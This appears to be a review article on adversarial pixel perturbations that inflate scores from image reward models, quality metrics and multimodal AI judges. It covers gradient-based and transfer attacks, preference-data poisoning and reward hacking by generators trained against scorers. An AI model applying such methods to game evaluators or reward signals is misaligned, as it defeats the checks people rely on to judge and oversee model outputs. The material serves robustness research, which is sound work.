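# Can imperceptible image changes manipulate multimodal reward models and AI judges?

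## How models score images and who could alter the pixels

An image scorer is a model that takes an image, usually with text, and returns a number. The number may represent how well a picture matches its caption, how much people would like it, or whether it complies with a safety policy. Developers use these scores to compare image generators, pick the best of several outputs, and filter out unsafe pictures. They also use them as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by adjusting its weights to raise the score. Human raters can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive, so models now do much of it.

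Pixel changes too faint for people to notice can greatly alter the output of a neural network that reads images. If someone uses such changes to raise an image's score without improving the image, the rise is score inflation. How easily this could happen depends on how the model computes the score and who can alter the pixels.

### Similarity scores and preference models

The simplest scorers compare two vectors. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, consists of a vision encoder, which turns pixels into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same for words. Training pulled the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushed mismatched ones apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a metric. For a caption vector c and an image vector v,

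CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The encoder they used takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and returns 512 numbers. Raw cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range towards 1.

Hessel and colleagues built the metric to grade captions, and developers of image generators later adopted it along with its faults. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP's text encoder tends to confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". The scores also fall in a narrow range. According to Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023) in *VIEScore*, any decent generator averages between 0.25 and 0.35, so small shifts can reorder a ranking.

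Preference models start from an encoder of this kind and continue its training on human choices. When developers use one to train or select another model's outputs, it is a reward model. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected choices from users of a web app, who typed a prompt, saw two generated images and picked one. They then fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on more than 580,000 such examples. The score s is still a product of a text vector and an image vector, but training now fits it to the choices. The predicted probability that people prefer image x₁ to image x₂ is

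P(x₁ over x₂) = exp s(x₁) / (exp s(x₁) + exp s(x₂)) = σ(s(x₁) − s(x₂))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

HPSv2 has the same form and starts from a CLIP model of the same size. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) trained it on about 645,000 choices from 57 contractors and kept another 153,000 for testing. ImageReward, introduced in *ImageReward* by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), differs more. It builds on BLIP, another vision-language network, and mixes image and text features before a small final network produces the score. It was trained on about 137,000 comparisons, and its loss uses the same σ of a score difference.

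These models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. PickScore predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts. HPSv2 reached 83.3% on its own test set, where one annotator matched another 78.1% of the time. But the test images were ordinary photographs and generator outputs that nobody had altered to fool a scorer, and the training loss constrains only score differences between images that annotators compared. Scores are also still bunched together. On the HPSv2 benchmark's photo prompts, the averages of 20 generators range from 24.50 to 27.99, so adding four points to each of the lowest-scoring generator's images would put it above the highest-scoring one.

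### Multimodal judges

A multimodal judge is a general vision-language model prompted to grade an image. It doesn't have to be trained on preferences, but it needs a judging protocol, the fixed questions and rules that turn its output into a score. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the protocols in use into three families.

One family asks a single question and reads off a probability. In VQAScore, the metric that Lin and colleagues proposed, the caption "The moon is over the cow" becomes a yes-or-no question about whether the figure shows that scene. The score is

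s = P("Yes" | image, question)

that is, the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes" as its answer. This works only where the judge exposes its word probabilities. The method remains current: *DEPICT* (2026), a recent scorer, uses it as one term beside a set of smaller questions.

Another family of methods scores an image by asking a judge several small questions about it. In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use a language model to break a caption into parts. If the caption describes a wet dog standing on a beach, the judge answers whether there is a dog, whether it is wet, what it is doing and so on. The score is the share of answers that match the caption, with an average of about six questions per caption. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) noticed that a judge may answer that a picture contains no motorcycle and then answer that the motorcycle is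 blue. Their version skips the colour question if the judge has already answered that the object is absent.

The remaining family has the judge write out a rating. In VIEScore, by Ku and colleagues, the model gives a rationale and then marks from 0 to 10 on several points. Some marks (α) concern how well the image meets the request, others (β) how natural and undistorted it looks, and the overall score is

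O = √(min(α₁, α₂, …) × min(β₁, β₂, …))

An image that scores 8 and 6 for following the request and 9 and 7 for appearance gets an overall score of √(6 × 7), about 6.5, because only the lower score in each pair counts. With GPT-4o as judge, the correlation between these scores and human ratings was about 0.40, compared with 0.45 between human raters. With LLaVA, an open model, it was below 0.1.

Wang and colleagues note that the same three families of protocols are used for safety checks, with a written policy in place of the caption and a higher score meaning a safer image. The protocols differ in how easily a small change to the image can raise the score. Even a very slight change can shift a probability, while a share of correct answers rises only when a wrong answer becomes correct. VIEScore uses the minimum of the written marks in each group, so raising its score requires raising the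 lowest mark in a group.

### What counts as imperceptible

A digital image normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A perturbation δ raises or lowers these values. Researchers limit the change to any single value to a perturbation budget ε, written as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. With ε = 8/255, the budget in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, each value may change by up to 8, or about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. All the values may change at once, each up or down independently, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

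*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) defines ε more generally, as an upper bound on some distance between the clean input and the altered one. Researchers choose which distance to use. The largest change to any single value is popular because it is simple to compute and enforce, but it does not reliably match what people notice. Eight steps of speckle may be visible in a clear blue sky but not in gravel. Sliding a whole photograph sideways by one pixel changes many values by far more than eight steps, yet hardly anyone would notice. Some distances follow perception more closely. LPIPS, which Wu and colleagues mention among earlier metrics, comes from fitting a network to people's judgements of how similar two images look.

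When a paper reports ε = 8/255 and calls the change imperceptible, it has shown that the change is small by one measure. Establishing whether people can see the change requires asking them.

Wang and colleagues also try adding black padding around the picture, drawing boxes around the main objects, and overlaying the caption in translucent letters. A person looking at the picture could notice these changes, so they pose a different kind of threat from a faint perturbation, even where both raise the score.

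### Access to the scorer

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). Without one, no test could disprove a claim that a system is robust. Here, the attacker wants a higher score and can change pixels within some limit. Of the three, the attacker's knowledge varies most between experiments.

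In a white-box attack, the attacker has the scorer's weights and can compute its gradient, which shows the direction to change each pixel value to raise the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the results. In a transfer attack, which falls between the two, the attacker computes the perturbation on a model whose weights are available and then tries it on another. Wang and colleagues call the transfer setting "gray-box", but *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses that word for partial knowledge of the target. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency, has a separate heading for transferability.

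*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* also explains that researchers favour white-box tests because they permit the strongest attacks and so give the most accurate measure of a defence. But success with full access does not show that an outsider could do the same to a commercial judge whose weights are secret. This limitation matters much less for open scorers such as PickScore and ImageReward, because their makers have released the models and anyone can get white-box access to them.

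An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. In the threat model of *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024), the attacker discovers that a defence is in place, changes strategy and attacks again. For example, if a judge blurs every image before grading it, an adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation that survives blurring. Attacks designed without the defence in mind are a much easier test, and *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) adopts the advice that every new defence should be tested against adaptive ones.

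### Who could alter the pixels

The most obvious attacker is someone who submits images for grading, such as a company that wants its generator to rank higher on a leaderboard or a user who wants an unsafe picture to pass a filter. Wang and colleagues describe a submitter who makes the image and can change any pixel of it, but can't alter the caption or policy, the questions or the rules for combining the answers. The submitter usually knows all of these, because judging protocols tend to be made public for fairness and reproducibility. If the judge's weights are open, the submitter can also mount a white-box attack; otherwise, they can query the judge, if the operator allows it, or try to transfer an attack developed on another model.

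An attacker who supplies preference data acts before the scorer exists and aims to change what a reward model learns. Two common ways of collecting this data give ordinary contributors no way to insert an altered image. In Pick-a-Pic, the web app generates the images, so users control the prompt and the choice but not the pixels. They must also log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and they risk a ban for judging too fast. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) still uses these choices, fitting rewards to the 631 users with the most recorded pairs. For HPSv2, contractors ranked pictures that the researchers gave them, and checkers reviewed at least a tenth of the tasks.

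*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) therefore has to assume more. In its label-controlled scenario, the attacker inserts complete records, each with a prompt, a preferred image and a rejected image, and needs no access to the parameters of the models in training. In its clean-label scenario, the attacker submits prompts and image pairs but cannot alter the labels, which honest annotators assign by choosing the better image. This attacker knows the reward model's design and has the weights of its underlying public encoder, such as CLIP or BLIP. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their threat model assumes access to the annotation workforce, which they cannot verify. This premise is plausible, since datasets do include images from outside sources. For *HPSv3* (2025), the successor to HPSv2, the researchers added 57,759 high-quality images, keeping those that an automatic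 aesthetic scorer had placed in the top tenth of their category. A supplier of such images would control their pixels but would also have to get them past the scorer.

Finally, the training process itself changes pixels when developers train a generator against a reward model, because it updates the weights that produce them. In Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL, the generator makes a picture by removing noise in 40 steps. At a randomly chosen late step, ReFL predicts the finished picture, has ImageReward score it, and passes the gradient of the score back through the pixels into the generator's weights. For an attacker, this would be called white-box access. Other methods use only the value of the score, which is closer to black-box access, though they can collect a great many scores.

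This kind of training has become common. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 text-to-image models. None had explicitly reported using reinforcement learning from human feedback before May 2025, but every one with a public technical report since August 2025 included it.

### Reward hacking

A generator trained in this way may learn to make better pictures, or only to get higher scores. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the second outcome, reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor results on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a trained model as hacking only if its true reward falls below that of the model it started from. Work on image generators often uses the term more loosely. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion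 Models*, apply it when the reward rises without a matching improvement in perceptual quality. If a generator's scores rise while its pictures stay equally good, it is hacking in this looser sense but not by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

People can't rate every image during training, so researchers often check with a held-out judge, a scoring model not used in training. Kim and Sim trained against HPSv2 and tracked scores from PickScore and ImageReward. This check is imperfect because PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP and may share its weaknesses.

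Kim and Sim regard reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack, and on paper the two look much alike. With s for the score, t for the caption, v for a finished picture and g for a generator that has weights θ and starts from random noise z:

- attack: choose δ to maximise s(v + δ, t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε
- training: choose θ to maximise the average of s(g(z, t; θ), t)

The attacker alters one picture and has to keep it looking the same, whereas training alters every picture the generator will make from then on. Those pictures have no original to stay close to, so no ε applies. Some methods penalise drift away from the starting generator, but that does not cap the change to any pixel. An attacker also wants the false score, while developers whose generator has learned to exploit a scorer are usually harmed by the false score. However, a developer could deliberately train against a leaderboard's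 public scorer to climb the rankings.

Reward hacking doesn't limit how much an image can change, which affects what it can prove. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes hacked generators whose pictures have garish colours, duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets. These plainly visible faults show that a scorer can reward bad pictures, which is a weaker finding than that it rewards changes nobody can see.

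## Why a small pixel change can move a score

A score can jump even when the picture looks the same. The standard explanation is that an image contains so many values that tiny effects on the score, all in the same direction, can add up to a large one. Errors on garish colours or bent tennis rackets are easier to understand, because such images differ visibly from the ordinary pictures the scorer was trained on.

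### The first-order bound

Take a picture with n pixel values v₁ to vₙ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and hold the caption fixed. The gradient of the score s has one entry for each value. Entry aᵢ is a slope: it gives the change in score per unit of change in vᵢ. If the changes δᵢ are small enough for the slopes to stay constant, then

s(v + δ) ≈ s(v) + a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ + … + aₙδₙ

The budget lets each δᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so an attacker can maximise each term separately. Where aᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε, and where it is negative, to lower it by ε. Either way the term contributes ε|aᵢ|, which gives

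largest rise ≈ ε × (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this argument to explain why image classifiers make confident mistakes on slightly altered pictures. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) derived the same formula for models that rate a picture's quality without an original to compare it with.

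For the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture, suppose the average size of a gradient entry is 0.00021, an illustrative figure. Moving one value by 8/255 then changes the score by less than 0.000007. Moving all of them, each in its better direction, raises it by

150,528 × 8/255 × 0.00021 ≈ 1.0

When a preference model predicts choices with σ(s(x₁) − s(x₂)) and two pictures have equal scores, altering one to raise its score by 1.0 increases the predicted preference for it from 50% to 73%.

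Liu and colleagues tested whether the sum of the gradient's absolute entries determines how much scores change. Scores from quality models with smaller sums tended to change less under attack. They also retrained the models with a penalty on large gradients, and for one model, HyperIQA, the typical change under a one-step attack fell from 19.2 to 7.9 points on a scale of about 100. Kim and Sim apply a related measure, reward sharpness, to the training of image generators.

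Doubling the number of pixel values, n, usually less than doubles the possible rise in the score. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) explains why. Developers start a network's training with smaller weights when each unit has more inputs, so the average gradient entry shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and the sum in the formula grows as √n. Going from 224 to 448 pixels per side therefore quadruples n but only doubles the first-order rise. The proof covers untrained networks of a simple kind, without the skip connections common in modern vision encoders. In experiments on small photographs enlarged to as much as 256 pixels per side, the √n pattern persisted after training, though strong adversarial training weakened it and eventually removed it.

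### Why random noise is the right control

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε. The picture changes by just as much at every pixel, but positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The average effect on the score is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

ε × √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

If all the entries are equally large, the typical score shift from noise is the attacker's rise divided by √n. For 150,528 values, √n is about 388, so noise typically shifts the score by about 0.0026 when the attack raises it by 1.0.

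Real gradients are uneven, which narrows the gap. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, worked out the ratio for classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the image. The ratio is about 0.8√n, or 310 here, for a gradient pointing in a random direction. It falls to 1 if the output depends on a single pixel value, because there are no effects from other pixel values to add up. Their estimates matched measurements on VGG-19, an image classifier, fairly well.

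Random noise of the same size as the attack makes a good control. If it raises a score as much as the attack does, the scorer is unstable and the attacker's knowledge of the gradient did not contribute to the increase. Wang and colleagues made this comparison at ε = 8/255 in their 2026 study of multimodal judges. With the open model Qwen2.5-VL as judge, Gaussian noise raised the average VQAScore by 0.16 points out of 100, while their strongest attack raised it by 13.6. These averages cover 750 images, so the effects of noise can cancel across images as well as within each one. Also reporting the average size of the shift, regardless of sign, would better show how much noise disturbs individual scores.

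Training a model on images with random noise also does little to protect it from adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and it still misread 86.2% of adversarial images. The error rate was 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on adversarial images.

### Projected gradient ascent

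Using the formula, an attacker can compute the gradient once and move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score. But the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the score at first may lower it later.

Projected gradient ascent deals with this by taking many small steps. At each step, it computes the gradient for the current image and changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the score. It then clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit, which is the "projection" in the name. Wang and colleagues used 100 steps against their judges.

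The procedure can get stuck at a local maximum, a picture that no small change would improve even though a better one exists elsewhere within the budget. This seems to matter little for simple classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports repeated runs from random starting points on two standard sets of small images. The runs ended at widely separated maxima, but the attacker did about equally well at each, and progress levelled off after a few steps. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that the procedure comes close to a local maximum in a reasonable number of steps, but only for networks whose weights are still random.

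Changing slopes also mean that the "first-order bound" is really an estimate. The true rise can be larger or smaller. Consider a judge whose score is the probability of "Yes", computed by applying σ to an internal number, and suppose a perturbation raises that number by 6:

| Score before | First-order estimate of the rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.25 |

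At a score of 0.01, the slope is almost flat but steepens as the score rises, so a small gradient at the original picture doesn't prove safety. At 0.75, the estimated increase is larger than the 0.25 left before the score reaches 1. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a version that holds exactly, replacing the sum of absolute gradient entries at the original picture with the largest such sum anywhere within the budget. Finding that largest sum for a big network is much harder than computing one gradient.

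Researchers disagree about how accurate the simple estimate is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient size predicted the vulnerability of their classifiers almost perfectly at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255. They concluded that adversarial examples are mainly a first-order effect. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that are exactly linear within small regions of image space but change slope at the borders. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the slope changed more often along the attack direction than along random ones. The paper takes this as a refutation of the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. That seems too strong as an argument against the adding-up effect, since a network's output can keep rising along a path even if its slope changes many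 times. The slope changes are still a reason not to treat the formula's result as a forecast at 8/255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* likewise reports that successful perturbations become less related to the starting gradient as they grow.

### Pixels compared with words

A multimodal judge takes text as well as pixels as input, but text is harder to optimise with gradients. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A gradient may indicate that the score would rise if a token's vector moved slightly in some direction, but usually no token has the resulting vector. The attacker has to substitute a different token and check the score, and a reader may notice the change. But a pixel value can take up to 17 levels at ε = 8/255, so the attacker can nearly always move it slightly in the direction the gradient indicates.

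Xiaosen Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied judges, offer a theoretical version of this contrast in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*. They derive a certified radius, a distance within which a proof guarantees that the model's output will stay the same, for changes to the image and another for replacing words with synonyms. They conclude that the image radius is smaller.

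The proof supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion. It covers only the first token of the answer and applies to a model that averages its output over random noise (randomised smoothing). The ranking also depends on how one equates an amount of pixel noise with an amount of synonym replacement, since the two have no natural common unit. Finally, a smaller guaranteed range does not prove that an attack exists just outside it.

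Xiaosen Wang and colleagues had full access to four open vision-language models and tried to make each one produce a chosen sentence by making small changes to the image. They tested 500 combinations of image, prompt and target sentence, and succeeded about 90% of the time. For example, all four models captioned a faintly altered photograph of boiling pasta as friends gathered around a pizza.

In another test, closer to what judges do, they asked the models whether an object was present in a picture that contained it. The models wrongly said no for fewer than 7% of the original images, but for about 99% or more after a perturbation of 4/255. Protocols such as TIFA build their scores from such questions. To inflate a score, an attacker would usually need the reverse error, a "yes" about something missing, but that answer is just as short.

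Long answers are harder to control. Plain projected gradient ascent failed to force exact sentences out of LLaVA, one of the four models, so the team had to improve the optimisation. Even then, longer sentences were harder to force. Judges are easier targets in this respect, since a "Yes" or a mark of 9 takes only a token or so. The perturbations also transferred poorly between models of different design, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about judges whose weights are secret.

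### Scorers that share a vision encoder

If two scorers use exactly the same vision encoder, a perturbation shifts the encoder's vectors identically for both. The second scorer's later layers determine whether its score also rises, but if they were trained on similar human choices, they may well produce higher scores for similar shifts.

PickScore and HPSv2 are a less clear case, because fine-tuning on different data has probably left their CLIP encoders related but no longer identical. Partial similarity could still be enough for a perturbation computed on one scorer to raise the other's score. In the worked example, suppose all gradient entries are equally large and the perturbation has the right sign for the second scorer at 55% of the pixel values. The other 45% push the score down, so the net rise is a tenth of the maximum, or 0.1. That is 39 times the typical effect of noise.

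Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived mathematically how large a perturbation must be to change a classifier's answer when the attacker is limited to a random selection of directions in image space. With 1% as many directions as there are pixel values, the perturbation must be about ten times the unrestricted minimum, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes. The result holds when the classifier's decision boundary curves little, and it suggests that an attacker needs at most a rough estimate of the target's gradient.

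Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the same altered image often fools classifiers with different designs or training data. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues found poor transfer, so we shouldn't assume the same is true of vision-language models. However, they counted an attack as successful only if the second model produced a particular output, while an attacker on a leaderboard gains from any rise in score. Only transfer tests on scorers themselves can show how often a shared encoder helps an attack transfer.

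### Rounding, resizing and human eyes

The derivation treats pixel values as continuous, but saving an image normally rounds them to whole steps. Rounding moves each value by at most half a step, and Franceschi and colleagues model it as random noise. On that assumption, its typical effect in the worked example is about 0.0001, far too little to undo a rise of 1.0. Rounding does erase any change smaller than half a step, so an attacker has to make changes at least that large. Changes close to that minimum can still work. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with a perturbation of one step.

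Resizing matters more. If a judge shrinks an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels per side, each value the encoder receives combines roughly 21 original values. When the shrinking is a simple average, independent noise partly cancels within each group, which reduces its effect by a further factor of about 4.6. An attacker who knows the resizing rule can shift all 21 values by ε in the same direction, so their average also moves by ε and the maximum first-order rise in the score stays the same. Without knowing the rule, the attacker may lose much of the effect, which is one reason an attack that works on an open model may fail on a commercial service.

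The mathematics does not model human vision, and Liu and colleagues assume that people would give the original and altered images the same rating. They chose attack settings that kept most altered images above 0.9 on SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, and compared the scores of the altered images with the human ratings of the originals.

Even a faint change can affect a picture's quality, so the rise in score may not equal the scorer's error. If a perturbation adds grain that people dislike, the error is larger than the rise. If it sharpens the picture slightly, part of the rise may be deserved. Telling these cases apart requires new human ratings of the altered picture.

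## Experiments on image-quality metrics and encoder-based reward models

The first direct evidence of score inflation predates PickScore and HPSv2 by several years. It comes from aesthetic predictors, networks that estimate how highly people would rate a photograph's looks. In *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction*, Murray and Gordo (2017) trained one on photographs from a website whose members rate each other's pictures from 1 to 10. To learn what the predictor was responding to, they set a slightly higher or lower rating as the target for each test photograph, then changed the pixels along the gradient until the prediction moved towards it. For most photographs, they could raise the average predicted rating, by up to a point or more, which is large compared with the predictor's typical error of about half a point.

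Murray and Gordo describe the changes as visually imperceptible, but they base this on their own inspection and give neither a perturbation budget nor a table of results. They also found it easier to lower a score than to raise it.

An aesthetic predictor's score can also change little when an image is visibly damaged. In *MediaEval 2019* (2019), researchers altered photographs so that a classifier could no longer recognise the scene. One kind of alteration ruined the look of the pictures, yet the average score from NIMA, a widely used aesthetic predictor, fell only from 4.26 to 3.98.

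### A benchmark of 15 quality metrics

Quality metrics rate the technical quality of a picture, such as whether it is blurred, noisy or badly compressed. A no-reference metric does this without comparing the picture to an undamaged original. People already had reasons to inflate quality scores. Microsoft's Bing has used image quality to rank search results, and some video encoders have a setting that tunes their output for a higher score on VMAF, a learned metric, but can make the video look worse.

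In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023), Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues ran nine attacks, all designed to raise a metric's score, on 15 no-reference metrics, 13 for still images and two for video. No earlier comparison had covered more than six attacks or more than 11 metrics.

Six of the attacks use the metric's gradient to compute a new perturbation for each image. One takes a single large step, and three take ten small steps, much like projected gradient ascent. Two are designed to make the change less visible, either by concentrating it in textured areas or by holding the average squared pixel error fixed. The remaining three produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern computed once on a training set and then added to any image. The budget was 10/255 for most attacks but 25/255 for two of the universal ones. That is about three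 times the 8/255 common in later work, so some of the altered images probably looked worse.

The main measure was the average gain,

gain = (1/n) × [(f(x′₁) − f(x₁)) + … + (f(x′ₙ) − f(xₙ))]

where f(xᵢ) is the metric's score for image i before the attack and f(x′ᵢ) its score afterwards. Antsiferova and colleagues first rescaled each metric so that its unattacked scores ran from 0 to 1. They then mapped all the metrics to a common distribution, because a rise of 0.1 may mean more on one metric than on another. They also computed a robustness score, which averages

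log₁₀( max(1 − f(x′), f(x)) / |f(x′) − f(x)| )

over the images. If an attack raises a score from 0.50 to 0.75, the gain is 0.25 and the robustness score is log₁₀(0.50/0.25), about 0.3. A higher robustness score means that the metric moved less.

The table gives results for eight of the metrics. The last two columns use energy distance, which measures how far the whole distribution of scores moved and is negative if the average fell.

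| Metric | Average gain, all attacks | Shift under an optimised universal pattern | Shift under a ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | −0.390 | 1.403 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | −0.024 | 1.203 |
| RankIQA | 0.184 | 0.295 | 1.063 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.632 | 0.836 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.279 | 0.756 | 1.011 |
| SPAQ | 0.671 | 0.605 | 1.514 |
| VSFA | 0.899 | 1.151 | 2.054 |
| FPR | 2.591 | 1.705 | 3.344 |

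FPR was the most vulnerable by a wide margin, with attacks raising its score by an average of 2.6 times the full range of its unattacked scores. FPR estimates the features of an undamaged original and compares the picture with them, and Antsiferova and colleagues suspect that this unusual design makes it so vulnerable.

They name MANIQA, MetaIQA, NIMA, RankIQA and MDTVSFA as the most resistant metrics and consider them safer to use. MANIQA's place on that list depends heavily on averaging, because the universal patterns lowered its scores and so offset large rises under other attacks. Under the ten-step attack in the table, its shift was the fourth largest of the 15. Someone who wants to cheat will pick the attack that works best, so the ten-step column is a better guide to security than the average gain. All 15 metrics rose under that attack, and CLIP-IQA, which is built on CLIP, moved least.

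The number of steps mattered for HyperIQA, another of the 15. One large step lowered its scores by 0.406, but ten smaller steps within the same budget raised them by 1.366. Evidently, the gradient at the original image did not predict the score 10/255 away well.

The comparison can't isolate why some metrics were more robust, because the 15 metrics differ in architecture, size and training data all at once. Antsiferova and colleagues point out that several of the robust ones crop or shrink the image before scoring it. But SPAQ also crops to 224 by 224 pixels and did badly, while MetaIQA does neither and had the best robustness score, 1.168.

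Antsiferova and colleagues used SSIM and two simpler measures of pixel difference instead of having people rate the altered images, and they acknowledge that they did not analyse how the attacked images looked. They also found that every metric became more robust when they allowed less degradation. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence that an attacker can raise quality scores without raising quality, but weaker evidence about changes too small to see.

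### Later work on quality metrics

The benchmark is public and still accepts new entries. MSU (2023), the Moscow State University group behind it, last announced an update in September 2024, when it added 23 metrics and brought the total to more than 40. Some of the new metrics compare an image with its original. The list of participants still names only the first 15 metrics, none of which is a preference reward model. MSU also runs a separate benchmark for defences, and much of the newer research is about protecting metrics. *FS-IQA* (2025) proposes a certified defence, and *BiRQA* (2026) proposes a more robust metric.

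*SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumption that the attacker has the target's weights. It treated each of four quality metrics in turn as hidden and computed the perturbation on the other three, with a budget of about 8/255.

Gradients from a single network contain a lot of noise that other networks don't share. To reduce it, the attack averaged the gradients over ten noisy copies of the image and over the three available models. It then discarded changes at pixels where the gradient was tiny or where a model of human vision predicted that people would notice them. On one set of photographs, the attack moved the hidden metric's scores by an average of 10 to 18 points out of 100, depending on which metric was hidden. A plain one-step attack computed on the best single model moved them by 8 to 12 points.

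The perturbations even transferred between quite different designs. The score from LIQE, a transformer built on CLIP, changed by 15 points on those photographs, although the other three metrics are convolutional networks, an older type of image model.

Only part of this movement is score inflation, because the attack raises scores of 50 or below and lowers the rest, and the averages combine both directions. The altered images had an average SSIM of 0.86 to 0.88 with the originals, so the added noise may have been visible, and a good picture with visible noise deserves a lower score. The attacker also has to know whether the hidden metric scored the original above or below 50. For leaderboards, the relevant finding is that small scorers trained for the same task have similar enough gradients for the attack to transfer between them. How far it would raise leaderboard scores is still uncertain.

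### CLIP under a very small budget

The cleanest result is for CLIP itself, which Ganz and Elad (2024) tested as a judge of image editing in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*. In this task, a model receives a photograph and a text describing how the result should look. The score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the text and the output image, without CLIPScore's factor of 2.5. Ganz and Elad scored edits by Imagic (a strong editing model), the unedited photographs, and images of pure noise.

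They then attacked the images with a budget of only 2/255, trying to raise the scores of the unedited photographs and the noise and to lower the scores of the real edits. Ganz and Elad repeated the test on CLIP-JEM, their version of CLIP trained against such attacks.

| Image | CLIP, before | CLIP, after | CLIP-JEM, before | CLIP-JEM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic edit | 0.3031 | 0.2053 | 0.2016 | 0.1951 |
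| No edit | 0.2740 | 0.3547 | 0.1811 | 0.1866 |
| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 | 0.0905 | 0.0959 |

After the attack, ordinary CLIP ranked both the unedited photographs and the noise above Imagic's edits. Part of that reversal came from lowering the edits' scores, which a cheating contestant usually couldn't do because they can't alter a rival's images. It is fairer to compare the post-attack scores of the photographs and the noise with the edits' score before the attack, which was 0.3031. The photographs still scored clearly higher, at 0.3547, but the noise scored about the same, at 0.3037.

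Scores for unedited photographs rose by 0.081, nearly three times the 0.029 gap that originally separated them from the real edits. A contestant could therefore beat a strong model on this score without making any of the requested edits. The design also avoids a problem with the quality metrics, where a perturbation might have made a picture slightly better or worse. Here, a photograph changed by at most two steps per value still doesn't show the requested edit, and a noise image still shows only noise, so none of the rise is warranted.

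Noise can also raise CLIP's scores when no attacker has optimised it. When Ganz and Elad blended Imagic's edits with random noise, ordinary CLIP scored some of the noisier versions higher than the clean ones. CLIP-JEM's scores fell as the noise increased.

Other researchers have pushed CLIP scores much higher by allowing larger changes to the image. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) presents single images that CLIP scores as better matches for the titles of famous artworks than the artworks themselves. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from a picture of sunflowers and optimised it for ten artwork titles and artists at once. The average cosine similarity reached about 0.66, far above the narrow range for ordinary pictures.

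Chen and colleagues limit pixel values only to a fixed range, so the values can move far from those in the starting image. Their result shows how much CLIP scores can be inflated, but not whether people would notice the change.

### Preference reward models and aesthetic predictors

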